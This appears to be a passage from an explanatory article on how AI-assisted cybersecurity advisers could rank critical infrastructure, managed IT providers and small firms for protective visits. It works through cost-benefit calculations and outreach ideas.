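In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 100 others signed an open letter, reported by Otto, asking governments and technology companies to help critical infrastructure organisations with small budgets. This approach gives priority to organisations where an attack could do the most damage. Ee and Kraprayoon would narrow the group, because the official American list of critical infrastructure includes shopping malls. They would also consider how long a service takes to recover. A well-protected power grid might be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

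A short calculation can compare the two rules. An adviser using AI needs 20 hours for a small office. Suppose a water utility needs 400 hours and both visits would cut the chance of a serious break-in by the same amount. The utility should come first only if a break-in there would do more than 20 times as much harm. If a break-in at the office costs the firm 5,000 pounds and its customers and suppliers 10,000, the threshold is 300,000 pounds. Several days without water in a town would probably cost more than that.

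The rule also ranks small firms against one another. A payroll bureau that pays the staff of 300 businesses might need 60 hours, three times as long as an ordinary office, and would come first if a break-in caused more than 45,000 pounds of harm. Losing the bank details of several thousand employees could easily cause that much.

One argument for reaching many firms is that, if most attacks on small firms are opportunistic, a programme that guards only important organisations leaves the likely victims unprotected. Governments also don't know which small firms are important, because nobody keeps a register of who depends on whom, and compiling one would use up defenders' head start over attackers. A programme that helps many voters may also be easier to defend at budget time, although Cyber Wardens was open to small firms everywhere and still lost its funding.

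The rules agree about managed providers and small software companies. These companies have many clients, and a break-in at one can harm all of them, as the theft of the ConnectWise credential did. If a country had 10,000 such companies and each needed 60 hours, 500 advisers could visit them all in nine months. That is still longer than the head start, but the same advisers would need 35 years to visit Britain's 1.4 million firms that have employees.

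This order leaves the joinery business with no IT provider until last, and such firms often have the weakest protection. A first-come, first-served queue would not help them either, because an owner who thinks the firm is too small to attack won't join it. An outside scan could find some of these firms without waiting for an application. The programme could then reserve some advisers' time for firms with a machine or router open to the internet, and phone those owners first.
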